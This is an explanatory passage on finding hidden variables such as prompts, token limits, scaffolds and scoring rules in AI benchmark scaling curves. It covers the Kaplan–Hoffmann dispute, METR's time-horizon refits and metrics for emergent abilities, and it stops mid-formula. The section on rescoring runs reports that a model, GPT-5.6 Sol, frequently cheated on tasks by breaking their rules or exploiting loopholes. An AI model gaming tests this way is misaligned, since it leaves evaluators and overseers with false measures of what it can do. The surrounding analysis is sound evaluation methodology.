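# How to detect hidden variables, such as elicitation settings, in benchmark scaling curves

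## What a benchmark scaling curve shows and how a second variable can change it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to measure what an AI model can do. A benchmark scaling curve is a fitted relation between a performance measure, usually the benchmark score, and one factor, such as training compute, model size or release date. People use these curves to see how much a larger model gains over a smaller one, and extend them to forecast the scores of models not yet trained.

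Both uses assume that nothing else important changed along the axis, but often something did. Evaluators may have given the newer models more time or a better prompt, and developers may have trained them on material that resembles the test. A hidden variable of this kind affects the score but is missing from the curve, either because nobody recorded it or because it was recorded but left out of the fit.

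### The points and the axes

Each point on the plot stands for one model, and its height is the score, typically the percentage of tasks the model got right. The horizontal axis most often shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a standard language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses this estimate for openly available models. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, so it took ten times as much compute. The axis is usually logarithmic,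 so every tenfold increase covers the same width.

How close two models appear on a scaling curve depends on the choice of x-axis. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This puts it close to Llama 2 70B on a compute axis but far from it on a size axis, and on a date axis the smaller model comes nine months later. A hidden variable that tracks release date can therefore be nearly unrelated to model size in the same set of models.

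The simplest curve is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models benchmark accuracy directly as a function of training FLOP. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so many researchers prefer an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this shape for reinforcement learning, where performance grows slowly at low compute, rises steeply in the middle, then saturates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-curves to public scores of frontier models, many of them closed.

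The points on a scaling curve may come from one model family, whose members share most of their training recipe and differ mainly in size, or from many. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) distinguishes standard compute scaling laws, which are fit within a single family, from its own curves, which span families. Combining families gives more points, but any other difference between the families can then affect the curve.

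### A score belongs to a model and its settings

To test a trained model, an evaluator has to choose the prompt, any worked examples, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and anything else used to get performance out of the model. These choices are the elicitation settings.

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, with 198 science questions that have four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, compared popular software packages for running it and found that they gave the model different instructions. The packages also differed in their default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. One package set it to 0 for models accessed over the internet, two set it to 0.5 and another set it to 1.0. People report results from all of these packages as GPQA Diamond scores. *Structured Prompts Improve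 Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali et al., 2025) argues that reported scores can reflect the choice of prompt as much as the model's capability.

Tasks with many steps, such as repairing software, require a scaffold (many sources call it a harness), which is the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. The inference budget limits the tokens, time or attempts a model may use on each test task. A low score under a tight budget is ambiguous because the model may have been unable to solve the task or may have run out of tokens. For this reason, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" and recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets.

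A benchmark score depends on both the model and the settings, but a scaling curve shows only the model. Readers can learn about the models from the curve only to the extent that they know whether and how the settings changed from one model to the next.

### One equation for the ways a setting can act

Take the simplest possible case, with two settings. Let E be 0 for the usual setting and 1 for a changed one, say a new prompt or a longer token limit. E can equally mark a difference in training, such as practice on material like the test. Let C be training compute. Then

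score = a + b·log C + c·E + d·E·log C

This is a straight line with intercept a and slope b when E is 0, and one with intercept a + c and slope b + d when E is 1. Logarithms are to base 10, and C is in units of 10²² FLOP, so c is the gap between the two settings for a model trained with 10²² FLOP. If C were in single FLOP, c would be the gap for a model trained with one arithmetic operation, which would not be useful. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let a be 40 points and b be 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

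If c is 5 and d is 0, the changed setting shifts every model's score up by 5 points, and the two lines run parallel. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about 3.2 times as much compute, which is half of a tenfold step on a log scale. An analyst who compares new models under the new setting with old models under the old one could report that developers now need a third of the compute for a given score, even though only the prompt changed.

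**A change of slope.** Now let d be 4. The changed setting adds 5 points at 10²² FLOP, 9 points at 10²³ and 13 points at 10²⁴. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as when a scaffold helps large models more than small ones. Interactions can mislead anyone who picks settings by testing small models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives suggestive evidence that some choices carry over to larger models and others do not. In the invented example, the gain shrinks to 1 point at 10²¹ FLOP and becomes a loss below about 5.6 × 10²⁰. An evaluator who tested only models below that level would reject a setting that adds 13 points at 10²⁴ FLOP.

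A **reversal** occurs when b and b + d differ in sign, so that more compute raises scores under one setting and lowers them under the other. For example, if b is 10 and d is −14, the slope falls from 10 to −4. A strict answer format could cause this if larger models tended to wrap their answers in long explanations that the marking program could not read. The two rising lines that cross in the previous example are not a reversal, because more compute raises scores under both settings and only the effect of the setting changes sign.

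Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units of the score. Suppose a setting multiplies every model's odds of success by 2.7. A model at 50% rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, while a model at 90% rises to 96%, a gain of only 6. The setting helps the stronger model less in percentage points, even though the odds change by the same factor for both. Near the floor or ceiling of a test, an estimate of d in percentage points therefore partly measures how much room is left on the scale.

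### A shift of onset

The straight-line equation cannot describe a curve that is flat at first. On many tests small models do no better than random guessing, and scores begin to rise only at some amount of training compute, the onset. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write such a curve as

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ·N

plus random noise. Here r is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% with four options, cₑ is the logarithm of compute at the onset, and α is the slope beyond it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ does the job that c does in the four-term equation: it is a shift.

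A hidden variable can also move cₑ. A small model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to handle the answer format, so its score stays at 25%. An easier format, or practice with the original one, could bring the same model above chance.

An onset shift is easy to mistake for a constant gain or a change in slope. Suppose α is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the changed setting moves the onset from 10²² down to 10²¹ FLOP. Below 10²¹ both groups of models guess, so there is no gap. The gap widens steadily from 10²¹ to 10²² and stays at 10 points above that. An analyst who has only models above 10²² FLOP sees two parallel lines and concludes that the setting adds a constant. If the models all fall between 10²¹ and 10²², the analyst sees different slopes and concludes that the setting interacts with compute. Identifying the onset shift requires models on both sides of both onsets.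 The θ term in the equation can't represent this shift, because it raises the flat part of the curve along with the rest.

### Fixed, moving with compute, or moving at random

How much damage E does to a curve depends on how it varies across the models on the plot.

If the evaluator gives every model the same E, the curve is valid for that setting. Its slope is b at one setting and b + d at the other, and both are equally correct. Problems arise when someone applies the curve to a different setting. It also matters what was held constant. If every developer on a chart used its own best scaffold, the policy for choosing a scaffold was fixed, but the scaffold itself varied.

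If E varies along with C, it is a confounder, and the fit attributes its effect to compute, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This usually happens because training compute has grown over the same years in which evaluators and developers have changed their habits. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) names calendar time as a prominent confounder in studies that compare public models. The paper uses "confounder" in a stricter sense, to mean a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. In that sense, the release date is the confounder, and a token limit that evaluators raised year by year is the path by which the date affects the score. Readers of scaling curves don't need this distinction, because the error in the curve is the same under either definition.

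The effects of compute and E are hardest to separate when every large model ran under the new setting and every small one under the old. No two models at similar compute then differ in E, so separating the effects depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

If E varies independently of C, it mostly adds scatter. The residuals, which are the gaps between the observed scores and the curve, get larger, and the slope becomes less certain but not biased. If E and C interact and half the models ran under each setting, the fitted slope tends towards b + d/2, or 12 in the invented example, which doesn't match the slope under either setting. König and colleagues similarly point out that an average over pooled model families may not hold for a particular family. With an interaction, the scatter is also widest where the two settings differ most, which can help reveal it. In a sample of only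 ten models, chance alone can put most of the favourable settings at the high end of C, even if the settings are assigned independently of C.

### Variables through which size acts

Some variables rise with compute because larger models cause them to, and their effects should stay in the curve. Suppose an evaluator gives every model the same generous token limit, and large models are still making progress on a problem after a million tokens, while small models stop making progress after fifty thousand. Productive use of tokens then rises because the models are larger, so the extra successes are part of the benefit of model size.

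Suppose instead that the evaluator gave the large models a higher limit. The limit then rises with size only because the evaluator set it that way, and some of the large models' advantage would disappear if the limits were equal.

An analyst should adjust for differences in token limits but not for differences in tokens used. Adjusting for a variable through which the cause acts blocks one path from cause to effect and biases the estimate of the total effect, as *Not always towards the null* explains. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) covers the general problem, which economists call "bad control", and provides diagrams for deciding which variables to adjust for. A table of compute, tokens used and scores can look identical in the two cases above, so an analyst can tell them apart only by knowing how the evaluator set the limits. The right adjustment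 also depends on the question. Someone comparing models of different sizes at exactly fifty thousand tokens has good reason to hold tokens fixed, provided they do not present the result as the whole benefit of size.

Some variables change alongside compute for other reasons and also carry part of its effect on scores. One example is what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, which means bringing knowledge of the test's tasks into training, for instance by mixing question-and-answer material into the training data. It differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. In their causal diagram, the date of training influences both compute and the amount of training on the test task, so the two can change together without one causing the other. But they also allow an arrow from compute to training on the test task, since a larger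 training set may contain more relevant material. In that case, removing the whole effect of training on the test task would also remove a little of compute's effect.

### The main candidates

| Candidate | What differs between models | How it can come to vary with compute or date |
|---|---|---|
| Training aimed at the test | Amount of training material that resembles the test's tasks | Developers add more of it once a benchmark becomes prominent |
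| Prompt and answer format | Wording, worked examples, multiple choice or free answer | Evaluators rewrite prompts for newer models |
| Inference budget | Tokens, time or attempts per task | Limits rise as models become able to work for longer |
| Scaffold and tools | The program around the model and what it lets the model do | Developers publish new models with new scaffolds |
| Scoring rule | How a program or a second model extracts and marks answers | Evaluators repair the marking program or change the second model |

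Most of these would make newer models look better, but a hidden variable can also make them look worse. Epoch AI notes that bugs at the companies that serve models over the internet particularly affect recent releases. If an evaluator counts failed requests as wrong answers, this lowers the newest points on the curve.

The factors in the table also tend to change together. A new scaffold usually comes with its own prompts, tools and sampling parameters, so E in the equation often combines several factors, and a gap between two scaffolds may not come from the part the developer advertises.

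## When a curve in one variable is justified

People use scaling curves to support three kinds of claim, and a curve can be adequate for one but misleading for another. A descriptive claim is only that the scores of the plotted models, as tested, rose by a certain number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. A predictive claim adds that the next model will land on the curve if its developer and evaluator keep the same practices. A causal claim is that a developer who gave an existing recipe ten times the compute, and changed nothing else, would gain what the slope indicates.

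Suppose compute alone adds 10 points per tenfold increase. Over the two tenfold steps on the plot, evaluators also gradually raised the token limit, which added another 5 points in total. The measured slope is then 12.5 points per tenfold increase, which correctly describes the data. A forecaster who extends the line by another tenfold step will also be right if evaluators keep raising the limit at the same pace. But a developer who uses ten times the compute and tests at the old limit will gain 10 points rather than 12.5.

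A descriptive claim needs only accurate scores, accurate compute figures and a curve that fits the data points. A predictive claim also depends on whether the curve holds beyond those points, and whatever else changed with compute must keep changing in the same way. A causal claim requires one training recipe and one set of elicitation settings for all the models, or a credible adjustment for the differences.

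"One recipe" has to allow settings to vary with model size, because large and small models train best with different ones. König and colleagues use "scaling recipe" for the rule that adjusts these settings as models grow. A bad rule can distort the curve, as in the well-known dispute about model size discussed below.

### Range, shape and a test on larger models

Noise in the scores causes less error in the slope when the models span a wider range. If each score is uncertain by 3 points and two models lie one tenfold step apart, the slope is uncertain by about 4.2 points per step. If they lie three steps apart, the uncertainty falls to about 1.4 points per step.

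The shape of the curve matters most near the ends of the scale. The straight line in the earlier invented example would pass 100% beyond 10²⁸ FLOP. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, avoids this because it applies the steady growth to the odds of success instead of the score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = g + h·log C

Here p is the share of tasks the model solves, C is training compute, and g and h are constants to fit. If the odds triple with every tenfold increase in compute, a score of 10% rises to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. The analyst also has to raise the curve's floor from zero to the guessing rate if the test is multiple-choice, and lower its ceiling if the answer key has errors.

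The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and real benchmarks may not follow it. Its main weakness is that low scores barely constrain its ceiling. For example, logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 60% can both pass through scores of 10% and 25% one tenfold step apart. Over the next two tenfold steps, the first curve reaches 50% and then 75%, while the second reaches 43% and then 54%.

Analysts check range and shape together by fitting the curve to all but the largest models and measuring how far it misses those. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They predicted training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Their curves extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude.

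Further out, the predictions became unreliable. When the team fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 training runs each, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. The reason resembles the ceiling problem. Each fit has to estimate the irreducible loss, which would remain at any scale, and those estimates varied widely. The same weakness affected a comparison of two model designs. One design was better throughout the tested range, but whether it was predicted to stay ahead beyond that range depended on whether the fits used a separate irreducible loss for each design or one shared by both.

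A held-out test can reveal a wrong shape or an interaction that grows with scale, but not a confounder that keeps rising with compute. In the token-limit example, the larger models would fall exactly on the 12.5-point line, so the curve would pass the test. Passing is therefore evidence for the predictive claim but almost no evidence for the causal one.

### Four types of validity

König and colleagues adapted a more general scheme from the social sciences. It starts from an ideal experiment, in which researchers train the full-size model many times both with and without a change to the recipe, then compare the average results. Nobody can afford this for frontier models, so every real study replaces some part of it with something cheaper, and each replacement brings its own risk.

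A result has statistical validity if the estimate is reliable despite limited and noisy data. It has internal validity if the estimate reflects a cause and not just an association. It has external validity if the effect also holds for the model of interest, which may be much larger or trained with a different recipe. It has construct validity if what researchers varied and measured matches the question they are asking. Roughly, a descriptive claim needs statistical and construct validity, a predictive claim also needs external validity, and a causal claim needs all four.

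Many curves come from a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that researchers train for the purpose. The researchers control the recipe, which protects internal validity, and they can train enough models to get a precise estimate. The main threat is to external validity because, as König and colleagues stress, experiments with small models alone cannot show that a trend continues at larger scale. Someone has to train larger models to find out. A held-out test checks the curve only up to the size of the largest model tested, so a curve that passes at 268 million parameters is still untested at 268 billion. Researchers also can't use smaller models to study an ability that appears only above some threshold.

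Curves in one variable have a good record of predicting training loss. König and colleagues cite developers at DeepSeek who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several studies in which such scaling laws held only while the training data mix stayed the same. If the question is about benchmark scores, measuring loss across a series of models also has a problem with construct validity.

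The other common source is a collection of published models. It includes models at the scale people care about, but nobody assigned their training recipes, so the main threat is to internal validity. Release date is one of several confounders. Selection adds another bias, because some developers test many variants in private and publish the best score. A high score therefore partly reflects how many variants they tried. To read the slope as a causal effect, an analyst must assume that high-compute models don't otherwise differ systematically from low-compute ones. Analysts can't test this assumption with the published data alone.

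Samples of published models are also small, because developers often keep parameter counts and training data secret. Some analysts therefore replace compute on the horizontal axis with a capability estimate extracted from many benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component of such scores is largely a proxy for model size. An analyst who treats it as an ability separate from model size also loses construct validity.

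### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the best size for a model

A ladder can be confounded even though one team trains every model in it, as a dispute over how large to make language models shows.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the model size that gives the lowest loss grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a model called Chinchilla to test their result, put the exponent at about 0.50. With 100 times the compute, a developer using Kaplan's exponent would train a model with 29 times the parameters on 3.5 times the tokens, while one using Hoffmann's would increase both by a factor of 10. Developers who followed Kaplan built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

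In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated Kaplan's approach and corrected it one step at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Parameter growth for 100 times the compute (RefinedWeb) |
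|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach, recreated | 0.835 | 0.864 | 47 times |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 26 times |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 16 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 14 times |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, decay dropped again | 0.497 | 0.518 | 10 times |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw estimate was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute they would have needed with smaller batches (a batch is the text a model processes between two updates). Porian and colleagues also reproduced the lower figure, getting 0.717 when they tuned the optimizer but kept Kaplan's counting and warmup.

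Kaplan's count of parameters and compute left out the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which raised the exponent. Suppose the best model size truly grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the smallest model and nothing of the largest, parameters seem to grow 100-fold and compute 1,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.67.

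During warmup, at the start of training, developers gradually raise the learning rate, which is the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. Kaplan used the same warmup of about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For small models, this was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra tokens to finish it. This made very small models with long training runs look like the best use of a small compute budget, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with the budget than it really does. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

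**Optimizer tuning.** Kaplan's batches held about half a million tokens for every model, so the best small models received only a few hundred parameter updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other setting of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, separately for each model size, and the exponent then matched Hoffmann's value. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training. Correcting that schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the runs that finally matched Hoffmann's value used no learning-rate decay.

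Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of this answer mostly with algebra. Kaplan had left out embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers), while Hoffmann counted all parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's published formula for loss in terms of Kaplan's parameter count and simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

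Pearce and Song also explained why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. In Kaplan's equation, which has no term for irreducible loss, loss scales as compute to the power −0.057. Hoffmann's formula gives an exponent of −0.155 to −0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible level. When Pearce and Song left out the irreducible term and used Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting parameters, they got −0.066 to −0.069.

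Pearce and Song agree with Porian and colleagues about counting, but they did not identify the warmup problem, and they set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88. The experiments by Porian and colleagues therefore give the fuller account.

Kaplan's warmup and batch size were the same for all models, but they hurt small models and barely affected large ones. Giving every model the same token limit or prompt in an evaluation may cause the same problem. The problem was not visible in R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, which was at least 0.998 for the recreated Kaplan fits and at least 0.997 for the fully corrected ones. Extrapolation exposed it better, because a simple curve for the loss predicted larger training runs well with the tuned optimizer but poorly with the earlier set-ups.

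### What later work added

Hoffmann's result has held up, although the original paper left some doubt about how many parameters its models had. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings, which differ by up to 15.2%, and all three lead to about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then distorted the counts on purpose and refitted Hoffmann's formula,

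loss = L₀ + A/Nᵖ + B/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the irreducible loss. Multiplying every N by the same factor left the exponent p almost unchanged. Adding the same number to every N, anywhere from about −40 million to +40 million, moved p from 0.20 to 0.48. A constant percentage shifts all the points equally on a logarithmic axis, whereas 40 million parameters are nearly the whole of Hoffmann's smallest model and a rounding error in the largest. An analyst who finds a mistake in compute figures should ask first whether it is proportional.

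Lourie and colleagues treat tuning as the most important factor. They tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable curve. But no regular curve appeared when they kept the best of only 4 combinations of training settings per model size. With 64 combinations a curve was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Equal tuning effort therefore leaves small models further from their best loss, which makes the gains from scale look too large.

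The apparent conflict between Lourie and colleagues' finding on parameter counts and Pearce and Song's arises because the two teams measured different things. Lourie and colleagues measured how well a curve predicts loss, and changing the formula's constants can compensate for a different parameter count. Pearce and Song measured the exponent for the best model size, which depends directly on those constants.

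A curve's range also includes the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Researchers often train every model in a ladder at the same ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that curves fitted to such models predict models with other ratios poorly, with an average R² of 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. A ladder built at 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a weak basis for predicting a model like Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

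Even a nearly perfect fit does not settle which formula to use. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula has an R² of 0.995 and a newer formula has 0.998, yet Hoffmann's has about three times the error when predicting larger models. For the most distant predictions there, the two are about equally accurate.

### From training loss to benchmark scores

The dispute over model size concerned only training loss, which usually falls smoothly. Benchmark scores are less orderly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues (2024) had tested series of models of increasing scale. They counted a task as regular if its score followed a simple curve in the loss that becomes a straight line after an exponential transformation. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores fell with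 scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The 39% reflects a strict standard that counts sudden jumps following an S-shaped curve as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate. An analyst who fits logistic curves would accept some of these tasks, but the uncertain ceiling would still be a problem.

Some of the irregularity may also come from the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear both in Gadre's study and in one by Magnusson and colleagues (2025). On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two teams used different testing software, with different prompts, worked examples and task formats, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA offered fewer answer choices. Their models also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison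 how much of the change came from the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues set aside one of the ten tasks, SIQA, because a version of the software Gadre used contained wrong answers.

The loss on the horizontal axis depends on which text the analysts choose to measure it on. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one text collection looked better than models trained on another when the analysts measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

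Other researchers are more optimistic. Gadre and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025) report that scores are roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this result and reports supporting evidence from several easy tasks, on which two different architectures followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

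These findings conflict less than they seem to. Two models with the same loss can have the same score on every task even if the score jumps or dips as the loss falls. In that case, a developer can use loss to compare the efficiency of two recipes, but not to predict what score a larger model will get. An average over many tasks can also rise smoothly when scores on individual tasks do not, so a good forecast of an average is weak support for a curve on a single benchmark.

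The 39% is not a base rate for today's benchmarks either, because it comes from one set of tasks, models and testing software. The comparison with Magnusson's results, which come from models of up to 1 billion parameters, shows how easily the pattern changes. Anyone extending a benchmark curve has to show that the benchmark scales regularly under the settings they will use, over a wide enough range of models for a trend to be visible.

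## Checking existing results for a second variable

An analyst can look for hidden variables without running any models, using published scores and what developers and evaluators have disclosed about them. These checks take little besides time, and they help the analyst decide which expensive experiment is worth running.

### Tabulating the settings

The first step is to make a table with one row for each point on the curve. Some columns describe the model: its family, developer, release date, parameter count, training tokens and training data. Others describe the test: prompt, worked examples, answer format, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts, scoring rule and benchmark version. It also helps to record who ran the test and when, because an evaluator who fixes a scoring script partway through a project will have two kinds of score under the same name.

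When the analyst can't find a value, they should enter "unknown" in the cell. Copying the value from the row above hides the changes they are looking for. Many cells will stay unknown because developers keep so much secret.

The analyst then sorts the rows by the quantity on the horizontal axis and reads down each column. The worrying case is a setting that changes only once, partway down.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much of such a table an evaluator can fill in. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, defined as the time a skilled human needs to do them. For each new model, METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and chooses one. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, within token and time limits, and checks whether the token limit was high enough.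 Reviewers examine runs that may involve cheating and change the scores where necessary. The scaffold therefore varies between models, but METR uses the same procedure to choose it. METR also publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can refit its curves.

The same page lists recent models that had no published time horizon in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Models like these should also have a row, because a curve through only the models chosen for testing may differ from a curve through all models.

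### Refitting the scores

Some points on a scaling curve are themselves the result of a fit, so a choice made in that fit can act as a hidden variable. METR's time horizons are a good example. The test suite has about 230 tasks, and each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for each model separately:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon.

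In a March 2026 note, METR described a mistake in this fit. The program was supposed to find the h and β that best matched the results, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every fitted curve shallower. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making the trend from weak to strong models steeper.

For example, suppose a strong model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak model solves 20%. If β is 1, the strong model's horizon is 4 hours and the weak model's is 15 minutes. If a penalty lowers β to 0.8 and both curves still match the one-hour results, the horizons become 5.7 hours and 10.6 minutes. The ratio between them grows from 16 to 32, although neither model's performance changed. METR's actual error was much smaller. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier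 models by less.

The note also covers other reasonable changes to the analysis. They matter most for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
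| Adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

Surprisingly, better results on short tasks can shorten the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability. The fitted curve was therefore shallower and crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

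The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign of memorisation. According to the note, the drop occurred because a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

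The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR's analyst added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Most of these changes shorten the horizons of the newest models and barely affect the old ones. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so estimates for the strongest models depend on the assumed shape of the curve where data is missing. How close each model's horizon is to the length of the longest tasks is therefore a hidden variable that rises with release date in a plot of horizon against date. A 40% reduction equals about three quarters of a doubling, which is a lot when comparing two consecutive models but much less over a long series. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source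 of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and found that reasonable refits generally stayed within its wide confidence intervals. Anyone repeating this check should refit every model under each alternative and compare the trends, because refitting only the top model would create a new inconsistency.

### Rescoring the runs

Scoring rules can matter far more than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours.

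Leaving the attempts out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the news site R&D World. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it says on its tracker that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

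The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR applies one rule to every model, so this variable would look harmless in a table of settings, but the rule's effect depends on how often a model cheats. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure lowers the newest points, and counting it as success raises them. Neither rule measures what the model would have achieved without cheating.

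An analyst who has the individual runs can rescore every model under each scoring rule and report the range of slopes. The final scores alone aren't enough for this, so the run logs are worth requesting from the evaluator.

### Changing the metric

On some benchmarks, scores rise sharply once compute passes a certain level. Wei and colleagues (2022) described abilities that appear this way as emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They claimed, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics give smooth and predictable changes.

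Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. Across five hypothetical models, the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The first three models seem unable to do the task, and the last seems to have acquired a new ability. Scoring each token separately would show steady progress.

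Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's team also accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold too, because a model gets full credit as soon as it gives the right option the highest probability. One continuous alternative is the Brier score, which for a single question is

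Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

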